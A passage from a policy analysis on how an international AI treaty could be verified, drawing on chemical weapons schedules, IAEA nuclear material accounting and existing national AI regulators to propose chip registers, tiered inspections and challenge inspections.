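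The Chinese system has one advantage over Article 5 for a foreign state, because the regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing and B can check whether a particular chatbot is on them. The EU's bans involve no general register of lawful systems, and the authorities mostly respond to complaints or open investigations. A treaty could use Chinese-style filing to identify services and European-style complaints to find problems with them.

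The Chinese measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a ministry that runs a model for its own staff. China and the EU regulate AI very differently, but both leave out the state's secret use of it, which a rival would most want to know about.

### Humans in military decisions: the Trump-Xi understanding

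Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports several versions of the rule from his remarks. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions". In a third, neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement.

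The broadest of these obligations would require a person to take part when a drone decides to dodge a missile, while the narrowest would let a general order an attack and leave every later decision to machines.

The official Chinese account doesn't settle which version applies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails", but Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that the White House did not respond to a request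 for further comment. The details therefore rest on an interview with one American official. The two countries had been more explicit two years earlier, when the White House published a statement that President Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as "major". Even with a clear definition, checking would be very hard. A weapon system could log each human approval, but the log would show only that someone pressed a button. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each and may accept whatever the machine recommends. The state could also turn off the approval step in wartime with a software change, so a peacetime inspection would prove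 little.

The Chinese and American armed forces both have reasons to reduce the time humans spend on decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He expects that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI's advice. In September, Frudd reports, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

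B could still collect some indirect evidence. Intelligence agencies already study published doctrine, purchasing contracts, officer training and military exercises for hints about how an army intends to use its machines. Espionage and covert influence leave even less evidence. Bessent's account of the understanding doesn't cover them, and in the same interview he complained about cyberattacks that used "dangerous" Chinese models.

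### Are these rules only promises?

A sceptic would say that if nobody can check compliance with a rule, only those who would have behaved well anyway will follow it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports this view. It bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a very large weapons programme after joining. Western governments learned much of its scale only in 1989, when a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

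Defenders of such rules reply that a promise can have effects at home. The same convention obliges its members to prohibit biological weapons on their own territory, and the chemical weapons treaty imposes a similar duty to legislate. Britain and the United States passed criminal laws to comply, so their police can arrest a private person who makes such a weapon. The convention also lets a state complain to the UN Security Council, but neither this nor the duty to prohibit the weapons at home stopped the Soviet programme.

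The AI Act gives the defenders some more recent support. The 81 parliamentarians could single out Belgium, Austria and Croatia because the law had set a duty and a deadline for meeting it. People can also enforce the new bans directly in court, so a victim in one of these countries does not have to wait for the regulator. In this case the promise does create duties and grounds for complaint, but partly because European courts can order a government to act.

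The defenders seem to have the stronger argument about private users and companies, since states usually want to stop people from making pathogens. A treaty adds a common list of offences, some records and a way to ask for help with a case. The sceptic is more convincing about the state's own use, because a domestic duty restrains an army only if a parliament, a court or an employee can challenge it, and these protections are much weaker in some countries.

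The understanding between Trump and Xi doesn't yet offer even the modest benefits the defenders claim. It has no published text, so an American officer who objects to an autonomous attack can't cite a rule from it, and neither can a Chinese diplomat who wants to complain about one. Congress could create a duty on the American side. Frudd mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI, but Congress has passed neither. A joint written definition of "major military action" would require little of either government. They still couldn't check on each other, but after an incident each could at least ask the other which person made the decision.

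## Matching scrutiny to risk: the chemical weapons schedules as a model

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction. Like a layered AI agreement, it combines a ban that depends on intent, quantity thresholds that determine which sites inspectors may visit, and a duty on each state to enforce the rules at home. Scher and colleagues took several parts of their draft from it.

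### A ban that depends on purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The treaty counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on toxicity; and law enforcement.

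Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's lists, and water companies use it every day. In 2021 OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of it on the town of Saraqib. A cylinder used that way counts as a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, without anyone having to add chlorine to a list.

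Inspectors can't see intentions, but they can weigh what is in the tanks. A company that says it needs 50 kilograms of a poison for research and stores five tonnes has some explaining to do. The same reasoning could apply to AI hardware: a hospital that declares 5,000 H100s for reading X-rays has far more than the job requires. (A catch-all rule for AI would need more than this, since a forbidden use may take very little computing.)

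Each member must also make the banned activities a crime for everyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. It must help other members with legal cases, tell the OPCW which laws it has passed, and name a national authority to deal with the organisation. Guidance from the UK government (2016) explains that the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 meets most of these requirements in Britain. The OPCW can therefore check that a law exists, while the police and courts handle anyone who breaks it.

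### How the lists grade scrutiny

The convention's three lists, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW watches a chemical. They do not define what a chemical weapon is. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria that members consider when they place a chemical on a schedule.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served as weapons or that pose a high risk. A chemical can pose a high risk because it is lethal enough to use as a weapon, closely resembles a listed chemical, or can be made into one in a single production step. Another criterion for Schedule 1 is that the chemical has little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, either because they are toxic or because they are ingredients of listed chemicals, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers former weapons, other toxic chemicals and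 ingredients that industry may make in large quantities.

The schedules reflect how much scrutiny would burden industry as well as how dangerous each chemical is. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is only in Schedule 3, because manufacturers use large amounts of it to make plastics.

A fourth category, below the schedules, covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. The US government's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain that states declare these plants to identify those that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. NACWC, India's national authority, notes that the exclusions include pure hydrocarbons and explosives.

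| Category | Examples | Annual quantity above which a site must be on the state's declaration | Annual quantity above which the OPCW may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for defence work | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2, special case | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, PFIB | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
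| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Remaining organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

According to NACWC's *Thresholds*, the inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold, although for Schedule 3 the ratio is closer to seven. Because of this gap, the OPCW receives information about many sites that it has no right to inspect routinely.

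Inspections also vary in intensity. A state may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and may hold no more than one tonne in total. Most production takes place at a single small facility, which inspectors visit and monitor with on-site instruments.

A Schedule 2 site declares what it made, processed or consumed, why it did so, and what it expects to do the next year. If the site later adds an activity, the state must report it at least five days before the activity starts. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice, normally stay no more than 96 hours, and come at most twice a year. They read records and take samples to check for undeclared chemicals.

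On their first visit to a Schedule 2 site, inspectors also assess how risky it is, and the OPCW uses the assessment to decide how often they return. One criterion is how easily the site could switch to making, storing and loading weapons. This seems the most useful detail for AI. Inspectors could ask how long it would take to convert a data centre that runs finished models into one that trains new ones. Annual visits might be enough if the conversion meant replacing thousands of cables, but a site that needed only new software would require constant monitoring.

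### Changing the lists

An ordinary amendment to the convention fails if a single member votes against it, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it. The schedules would soon be out of date under that rule, so technical changes follow a simpler procedure:

1. A member proposes a change, and the OPCW's director-general evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a group of 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
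3. If the council recommends the change, members have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change passes.
4. If someone objects, all members decide at their next annual conference, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus.
5. The change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it.

Even without an objection, this can take 360 days.

Members first used the procedure to add weapons to Schedule 1 after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018. Novichoks were not yet on the schedules, although the general purpose criterion already banned them as weapons. The annual conference agreed to add four entries in November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020. According to NTI, they cover two families of Novichoks, one single Novichok and two families of carbamates, another group of nerve poisons.

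Listing families of chemicals saves a lot of work because one entry can cover every variant of a molecule within stated limits, including variants that nobody has made yet. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members had declared by the end of 2023, and 84 of them come from the 2019 additions.

The change took 27 months from the attack. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same ability would need about a twelfth of the computing after 27 months (3^2.25 ≈ 12), so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 8 × 10^23 to cover equally capable models. An AI treaty probably needs an emergency power like the thirty-day changes in MIRI's draft, with the slower procedure used for permanent changes.

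### What AI tiers might look like

The table below adapts the four chemical categories to AI. The figures and ratings come from drafts and company policies described earlier: 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP from *A Narrow Path*, 10^24 FLOP and 16 H100-equivalents from MIRI, and "High" and "Critical" from OpenAI. The tiers are only illustrative. "Yes", "partly" and "no" show whether a cell has a counterpart in the convention.

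| Tier | Compute | Tested capability | Type of facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Schedule 1 | Above 10^27 FLOP (partly) | Critical (no) | One small research site under permanent monitoring (yes) |
| Like Schedule 2 | 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP (partly) | High (no) | Data centres built for training (yes) |
| Like Schedule 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP (partly) | Below High, but could reach it with modest further training (partly) | Data centres that mainly run finished models (yes) |
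| Like other chemical plants | No declared run, but more than 16 H100-equivalents (yes) | Not tested (no) | Other sites that could switch to training (yes) |

The facility column transfers best, because a data centre, like a chemical plant, has an address, an owner and equipment that inspectors can count.

The closest counterpart to a compute threshold in the Chemical Weapons Convention is the 200-tonne threshold for ordinary chemical plants. The solvent that such a plant makes may be harmless, but the quantity matters because a plant that size might be able to make something worse. Similarly, a large amount of training compute matters because it might produce a dangerous model. The quantities in Schedules 1 to 3 are a poorer match because they measure chemicals already known to be dangerous, such as nerve agents, and ten times as much training compute doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous.

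The capability column has almost no counterpart in the chemical weapons schedules. Sarin is as toxic today as it was in 1997, and two competent laboratories will agree on what it is. A model's measured ability depends on the tester's effort and scoring rules, and its real ability can grow after the test if someone gives it better tools or trains it further. Suppose the model in state A, which took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is rated below High. A customer might move it into a higher tier by adding 10^23 FLOP of specialised training, less than 0.2% of the original amount.

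The chemical weapons schedules offer a partial answer in how they treat ingredients. Schedule 1 includes some chemicals mainly because they can be turned into a nerve agent in a single step. An AI treaty could likewise rate a model by what a skilled team could get it to do with an agreed budget for tools and further training. However, chemists know the steps that lead to a nerve agent, while AI testers would have to guess which methods people might later invent.

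A model can also fall into different tiers on different measures. The imaginary model would be in the second tier on compute, but a Critical rating would put it in the first. The strictest of these tiers should apply. This would keep a small but dangerous model from escaping strict scrutiny, provided someone had a reason to test it.

The top tier is a bigger political problem. The convention's strictest controls cost industry little because hardly anyone has a lawful use for sarin. The most capable AI models are among the most valuable products in the world, so a treaty that treated them like Schedule 1 chemicals would meet much stronger opposition. Copying is also a problem, because a developer with permission for one dangerous model can copy it to as many chips as it can find, whereas a one-tonne limit on nerve agents restricts how many people a state could kill with them.

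### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections take place only at sites that states have declared, but any member may request a challenge inspection of any location in another member's territory. The director-general must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border or airport. After they arrive, the state has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The state may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has obeyed the rules.

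The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the state that asked nor the state under suspicion may vote.

Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The rules may partly explain why. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose a spy or reveal what a satellite can see. Afterwards the council examines whether the requesting state abused its right, and may consider making it pay some of the costs. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state comes away with a favourable report. Members can also take milder steps, such as asking for a clarification, which the other state must provide within ten days.

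The right to request an inspection may deter cheating even when nobody uses it, but it probably deters less the longer it goes unused, particularly when states publicly accuse each other of violations and still don't ask for an inspection.

Scher and colleagues model their version on the convention's, with several changes:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote against it | Every council member must approve it |
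| Vote of the suspected state | None | A veto, if it is on the council |
| Access to the site | Up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Annual limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |
| Choice of inspectors | The director-general chooses the team | Both states must approve them |

The council would start with only the United States and China as members, so each could block any inspection of itself. The two countries with the most AI chips would be inspected only if they agreed, while a French or Indian site could be inspected against its government's wishes. This is a serious weakness because the design relies on inspections to find hidden chips.

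MIRI's draft partly makes up for it. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. A veto would also look suspicious. But B would still have no evidence from inside the building, and A could always claim to be protecting a military secret.

One solution is to copy the convention and take away the suspected state's vote. On a council of two, the other state could then order an inspection by itself. The limit of 20 a year would protect against abuse, so the draft may not need the veto as well.

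The 24-hour deadline works better for inspecting hardware than software. Nobody can quietly remove 10,000 chips and their cooling system in a day, especially since the draft lets officials watch the site and search departing vehicles. A hundred chips would be easier to move. The imaginary model's parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on a matchbox-sized drive, and the operator could send an encrypted copy elsewhere and wipe the machines before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors might then find a suspicious cluster but be unable to establish what the operator had trained on it.

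Because B is limited to 20 inspections, it also needs good intelligence before using them. If B suspected 200 buildings equally and one held a secret cluster, 20 inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it.

### Do more dangerous weapons get stricter checks?

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, an article published by Uppsala University, examined whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

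- the number of ways to check compliance (weight 2.0);
- how much access inspectors get (2.0);
- whether checks happen automatically, or a state can delay or refuse them (1.5);
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5);
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means.

The last two have lower weights, because the researchers regard them as part of the institutional framework rather than as direct checks on weapons.

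Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk ones. The top four all concerned nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them: START I (58.69), New START (56.84), the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention was an outlier, scoring only 18.82 although it covers weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, was another, scoring 36.47, above the average for high-risk agreements.

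Wan and colleagues think politics explains these cases better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand strict checks of each other because they had similar weapons and similar reasons for distrust. Agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks even when the weapons are just as dangerous. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by certain events to be easier to agree on than deep access to models and training data.

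This is modest evidence. The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its weights are judgements that readers can change in an online tool. It measures what agreements provide for, which may differ from what states do. For example, a right to request challenge inspections could raise an agreement's score even if no state used it. The article gives no score for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

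Still, the finding about politics supports MIRI's decision to build its agreement around two rivals of similar strength. Wan and colleagues also conclude that when a state has reason to cheat, whether checks work depends most on access and triggers. MIRI's veto weakens the trigger, the area in which the Cold War treaties were strongest.

### Syria as a test

Syria joined the convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW helped remove and destroy. The OPCW's council gave inspectors more access than usual, including to sites that other members linked to the weapons programme.

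The OPCW nevertheless reported for years that it couldn't regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. In 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN-OPCW inquiry held the Syrian government responsible. According to NTI, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation in April 2021. In December 2024, after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained in the country. The new government promised full cooperation in May 2025.

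The graded system helped remove most of the weapons Syria had declared, and the general purpose criterion let investigators treat chlorine attacks as violations. But a schedule only determines how closely inspectors look at what a state has declared, so better criteria or lower thresholds would not have revealed a site that Syria left out. Much of the opportunity to find these sites came from a change of government, which no treaty can plan for.

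An AI agreement would have the same difficulty with chips that a state already owned when it joined, and delay could do even more harm. Syria was suspended seven and a half years after its accession. In that time, 100 hidden H100s, which would fit in one shipping container, could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, more than nine times the limit for a training run in MIRI's draft.

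## National authorities and the accounting of chips

Finding missing chips requires a record of how many there should be. Under nuclear safeguards, which are used to check that civilian uranium and plutonium do not end up in weapons, each state keeps its own records, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tests them against its own measurements. An AI treaty could divide the work in the same way, with each state's national authority keeping a register of chips and an international agency checking it on behalf of the other states.

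### Who keeps the books

The division comes from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model agreement usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It requires the state to run a national accounting system. The IAEA must make full use of that system and avoid unnecessary duplication, but it must also take its own measurements. According to the IAEA, a national organisation was meant to lay the foundations for the international checks as far as possible.

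The state divides its facilities into "material balance areas", places where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and count what is there. For each area, the IAEA reports how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. If the IAEA can't verify that no material went to weapons, its board may report the matter to the UN Security Council, even without proof of theft.

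A state with good records gets fewer inspections. The model agreement requires the IAEA to consider how promptly the state reports, how well its figures match the agency's own, and whether plant operators are independent of the state's accounting system. If a cloud company's employees kept state A's chip register, the agency would have good reason to inspect more often.

### The material balance

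The basic calculation is the one a shopkeeper does at a stocktake:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a large data centre in state A starts the year with 100,000 H100s. It receives 40,000, ships 5,000 to another site and scraps 2,000. It should have

100,000 + 40,000 − 5,000 − 2,000 = 133,000

chips at the end of the year. Inspectors find 132,600, so 400 are missing, or 0.3%.

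A 0.3% discrepancy in the accounts of a uranium fuel factory might be only measurement error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists the error to expect from different kinds of plant, with a standard deviation of 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. These errors arise because powders and liquids stick to pipes and no scale is perfect. If a reprocessing plant handled 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, 1% would be 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

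Where a plant handles whole objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the glossary says the difference should be zero. Any other result calls for an investigation, although the cause may be a clerical mistake. Chips are also whole objects, and in that respect they are easier to account for than plutonium.

The authority has to investigate quickly. 400 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI agreement, in about 72 days. If they left the building the day after the last annual stocktake, they could perform five times that much computation before the next stocktake.

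INFCIRC/153 sets the goal of "timely detection" of "significant quantities", and a treaty could define both terms for chips. The significant quantity would be the number of chips that can finish a forbidden run before the next count. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that is about 79 chips if counts are annual, 320 if quarterly and 960 if monthly. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within a month. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would make each of these chip quantities ten times larger and the accounts much easier to keep.

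### Serial numbers, seals and broken chips

An inspector who counts 133,000 chips can confirm how many objects are in the building, but not whether they are the declared chips. Serial numbers help if the inspector compares them with both the operator's list and the manufacturer's. An operator could still copy the number onto an older or broken chip and take the good one away. To catch this, the inspector could disconnect a server from the network and give it a calculation that only the declared type of chip can finish in the expected time.

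The inspector would only need to test a random sample of chips. Suppose the operator claims to have all 133,000 but 400 are missing. Picking about 1,000 of the claimed chips at random would give the inspector a 95% chance of selecting at least one that is missing.

But H100s usually come in servers of eight, and a thief would probably take whole servers. The 400 chips would then be 50 servers out of 16,625. An inspector who tested 1,000 chips by opening 125 servers would have only a 31% chance of finding a gap, and would need to check about 970 servers to get back to 95%.

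The sample also has to grow in proportion to the size of the site, because 400 chips are equally dangerous wherever they come from. An AI treaty therefore shouldn't copy the formula in INFCIRC/153, which caps the yearly inspection effort at a plutonium plant at 30 × √E person-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput in kilograms. A plant with 400 kg gets at most 600 person-days, and one with 1,600 kg gets at most 1,200, which is only twice the inspection for four times the plutonium.

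Inspectors can save work with seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. The IAEA uses them on reactors that run for about 18 months between refuellings, so inspectors don't count the fuel in the core until the operator next opens it. Each seal has a unique number and markings, and some types contain a circuit that records every opening.

A data centre is harder to seal because chips break. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 133,000 chips would have about 8,000 faults a year. Not every fault means a replacement, but technicians would often be opening sealed cabinets, and an operator could easily blame breakdowns for 400 missing chips.

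The treaty would therefore need a strict rule about scrap. Under INFCIRC/153, material leaves the accounts only when the IAEA determines that nobody can use or recover it. An equivalent rule for chips would be to keep every dead chip until an inspector has seen it destroyed. Otherwise, if a repair shop fixed a fifth of the 2,000 scrapped chips in the example, A would have 400 working chips that it had written off in its records.

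When the 5,000 chips are resold, the seller reports what it shipped, the buyer reports what arrived, and the agency compares the two records. A buyer in a country outside the treaty might not provide the second record. For nuclear exports, INFCIRC/153 normally requires notice at least two weeks before the seller prepares the shipment. It also requires small shipments to the same country over three months to be counted together, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by splitting an order. The MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would need a similar rule, or a buyer could accumulate chips by buying 15 at a time.

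The accounts don't record renting, because rented chips stay where they are. Even a perfect register shows only where each chip is and who owns it, so the agency still needs the methods of the compute layer to find out what a chip computed.

### What the accounts leave out: Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, checked the declared reactor fuel and found none missing. At the same time, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium, partly at other sites and partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

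INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records, so an inspector who had checked the reactor could not enter the building next door as part of the same routine inspection. Inspectors could carry out a special inspection, but only after consulting the state. The programme came to light only after a war and a Security Council resolution that let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq.

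The material balance had worked as designed. It tests whether a state's declaration is correct, and Iraq had never declared its enrichment plants. As Nuclear Engineering International explains, the IAEA now has to verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. States that accept it declare much more, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle and factories that make parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit undeclared buildings, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with as little as two if they are already at the site. Inspectors still spend most of their time on the accounts. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, 183 of that year's 3,011 field verifications, about 6%, were visits under these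 wider access rights.

A chip treaty could require similar supporting declarations, covering things such as large new power connections, orders for industrial cooling and purchases of the special memory that AI chips need. But it would lack the protocol's best detection tool, which is testing for the microscopic particles that work with uranium scatters. Wiping a wall with a cloth can pick up enough of them to reveal what people did in a room years earlier. A training run leaves no such particles, so an inspector who reached an undeclared building after the operator had removed the chips would find empty racks at most.

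Good records can quickly lose their value when inspections stop, as happened in Iran. After Israel attacked it in June 2025, Iran barred the IAEA from its enrichment sites. A year later, the agency still could not verify the uranium stockpile, and experts worried that Iran might be moving it to undeclared sites (Yamaguchi and Gambrell 2026, *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*). The last estimate before the conflict was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said his inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

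In a letter of 29 January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without new declarations and access it could not conclude that the declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. IAEA (2026) quotes both letters. Chips are easier to move than enriched uranium and need no special containers, so B should probably assume A's register is out of date within weeks of losing access.

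INFCIRC/153 also contains an exemption that could ruin a chip register if an AI treaty copied it. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military purpose that the treaty allows, such as fuel for a submarine. It must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition, but the agency cannot veto the military activity or demand classified details about it. Under the same rule, a state could move 50,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours, to an army data centre and report only the number of chips.

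The model agreement also applies only to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, both nuclear-armed, let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites under voluntary agreements. Both countries also lead the world in AI, so inspectors would have little left to verify if a chip treaty made the same exception for them.

### Regional checks between the state and the agency

In some places another organisation stands between the national authority and the IAEA. One example is Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and can enter plants in every member state, so a German operator answers to officials whom the German government doesn't control.

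The IAEA and Euratom took years to agree on how to divide their work. The European Commission (1979) described "lengthy and difficult discussions" over how to carry out their joint agreement. The IAEA could not simply accept the findings of a body that belonged to the states under inspection, while Euratom saw little reason for the IAEA to repeat its work. They eventually shared equipment and inspected many sites together.

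The Brazilian-Argentine agency, known as ABACC, began in 1991, after the two countries, then rivals, had each run secret nuclear programmes. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Most of the inspectors are specialists from the two countries' nuclear institutions. The IAEA also inspects both countries and draws its own conclusions.

ABACC looks like the better model for an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would send people with a strong motive to find discrepancies, and neither would have to trust an outside body to be thorough. But Brazil and Argentina had become democracies and decided to end their rivalry before they set up ABACC, and it might not have worked ten years earlier. Euratom's approach would suit the EU, which already has a common AI regulator.

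### Which bodies could do the job

No existing AI body keeps a complete register of chips. The table shows the most likely candidates in late 2026.

| Body | Where it sits | Can it compel AI companies? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, including fines | No chip register, no role in military AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | No | Depends on voluntary access |
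| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Department of Commerce | No | Depends on voluntary access, small staff |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Department of Commerce | Yes, over exports | Little control over chips that stay in the country |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Central government and Communist Party | Yes, over public AI services | No role in the state's internal systems |

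The AI Office has the widest legal powers over AI models. A company must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This notice is already close to a treaty declaration. The office can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, though they also work on industrial policy and research.

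The UK institute has over 100 technical staff and more experience of testing frontier models than most regulators, but Parliament has given it no power to demand models from companies. CAISI is in the same position with fewer staff. Both could run the evaluation layer if a law required companies to cooperate, but neither has particular expertise in counting hardware.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, knows more about chips than any of the AI institutes. Its records start with exports, so a chip that goes from a factory in Arizona to a data centre in Texas need not appear in them. To account for such chips, Washington would have to extend the bureau's authority or create a new body.

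China also splits responsibility among agencies. The Cyberspace Administration handles filings for public AI services, while industry and planning ministries deal with data centres and chip supply. The Chinese government could probably combine their records faster than the US Congress could pass a law. Foreigners would find it harder to judge the result, since the Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party and publishes little about its internal work.

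American states have started to build parts of their own oversight systems. Under California's 2025 law on frontier models, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Mandatory outside audits have been harder to pass. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required them every year, and legislators removed a similar requirement from the 2025 bill before passing it.

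New York City's experience suggests that an audit law needs an active regulator. Since 2023 the city has required employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias each year. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.

A US state can't sign a treaty for the whole country, and none of these laws covers chips. But a national authority could still use the reports and auditors they produce.

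Older treaties provide examples of fully established national authorities. Britain's chemical weapons authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. By law, the minister must report to Parliament every year, and the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the authority's declarations, inspections and licences. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the US On-Site Inspection Agency, created in 1988 for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The agency trained American inspectors, organised their visits to Soviet and later Russian sites, and escorted the other side's inspectors around American ones. An AI authority in either country would also need to organise inspections abroad and escort foreign inspectors at home.

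### How many inspectors it would take

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,300 locations (Nuclear Engineering International), or about 11 days per location.

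The OPCW is much smaller, with about 100 inspectors and 200 industrial inspections planned for 2025, roughly one for every 15 IAEA verifications. The comparison is loose because a chemical inspection can last four days, while an IAEA visit may be much shorter.

An agency the size of the IAEA could do one count a year at every data centre above 10 MW, since there are probably no more than about 1,300. If testing a server takes five minutes, one inspector would need ten working days to test the 970 servers in the earlier example, which is close to the IAEA's average. Monthly counts would take twelve times as much work, and no existing inspectorate could come close to covering the many thousands of smaller sites.

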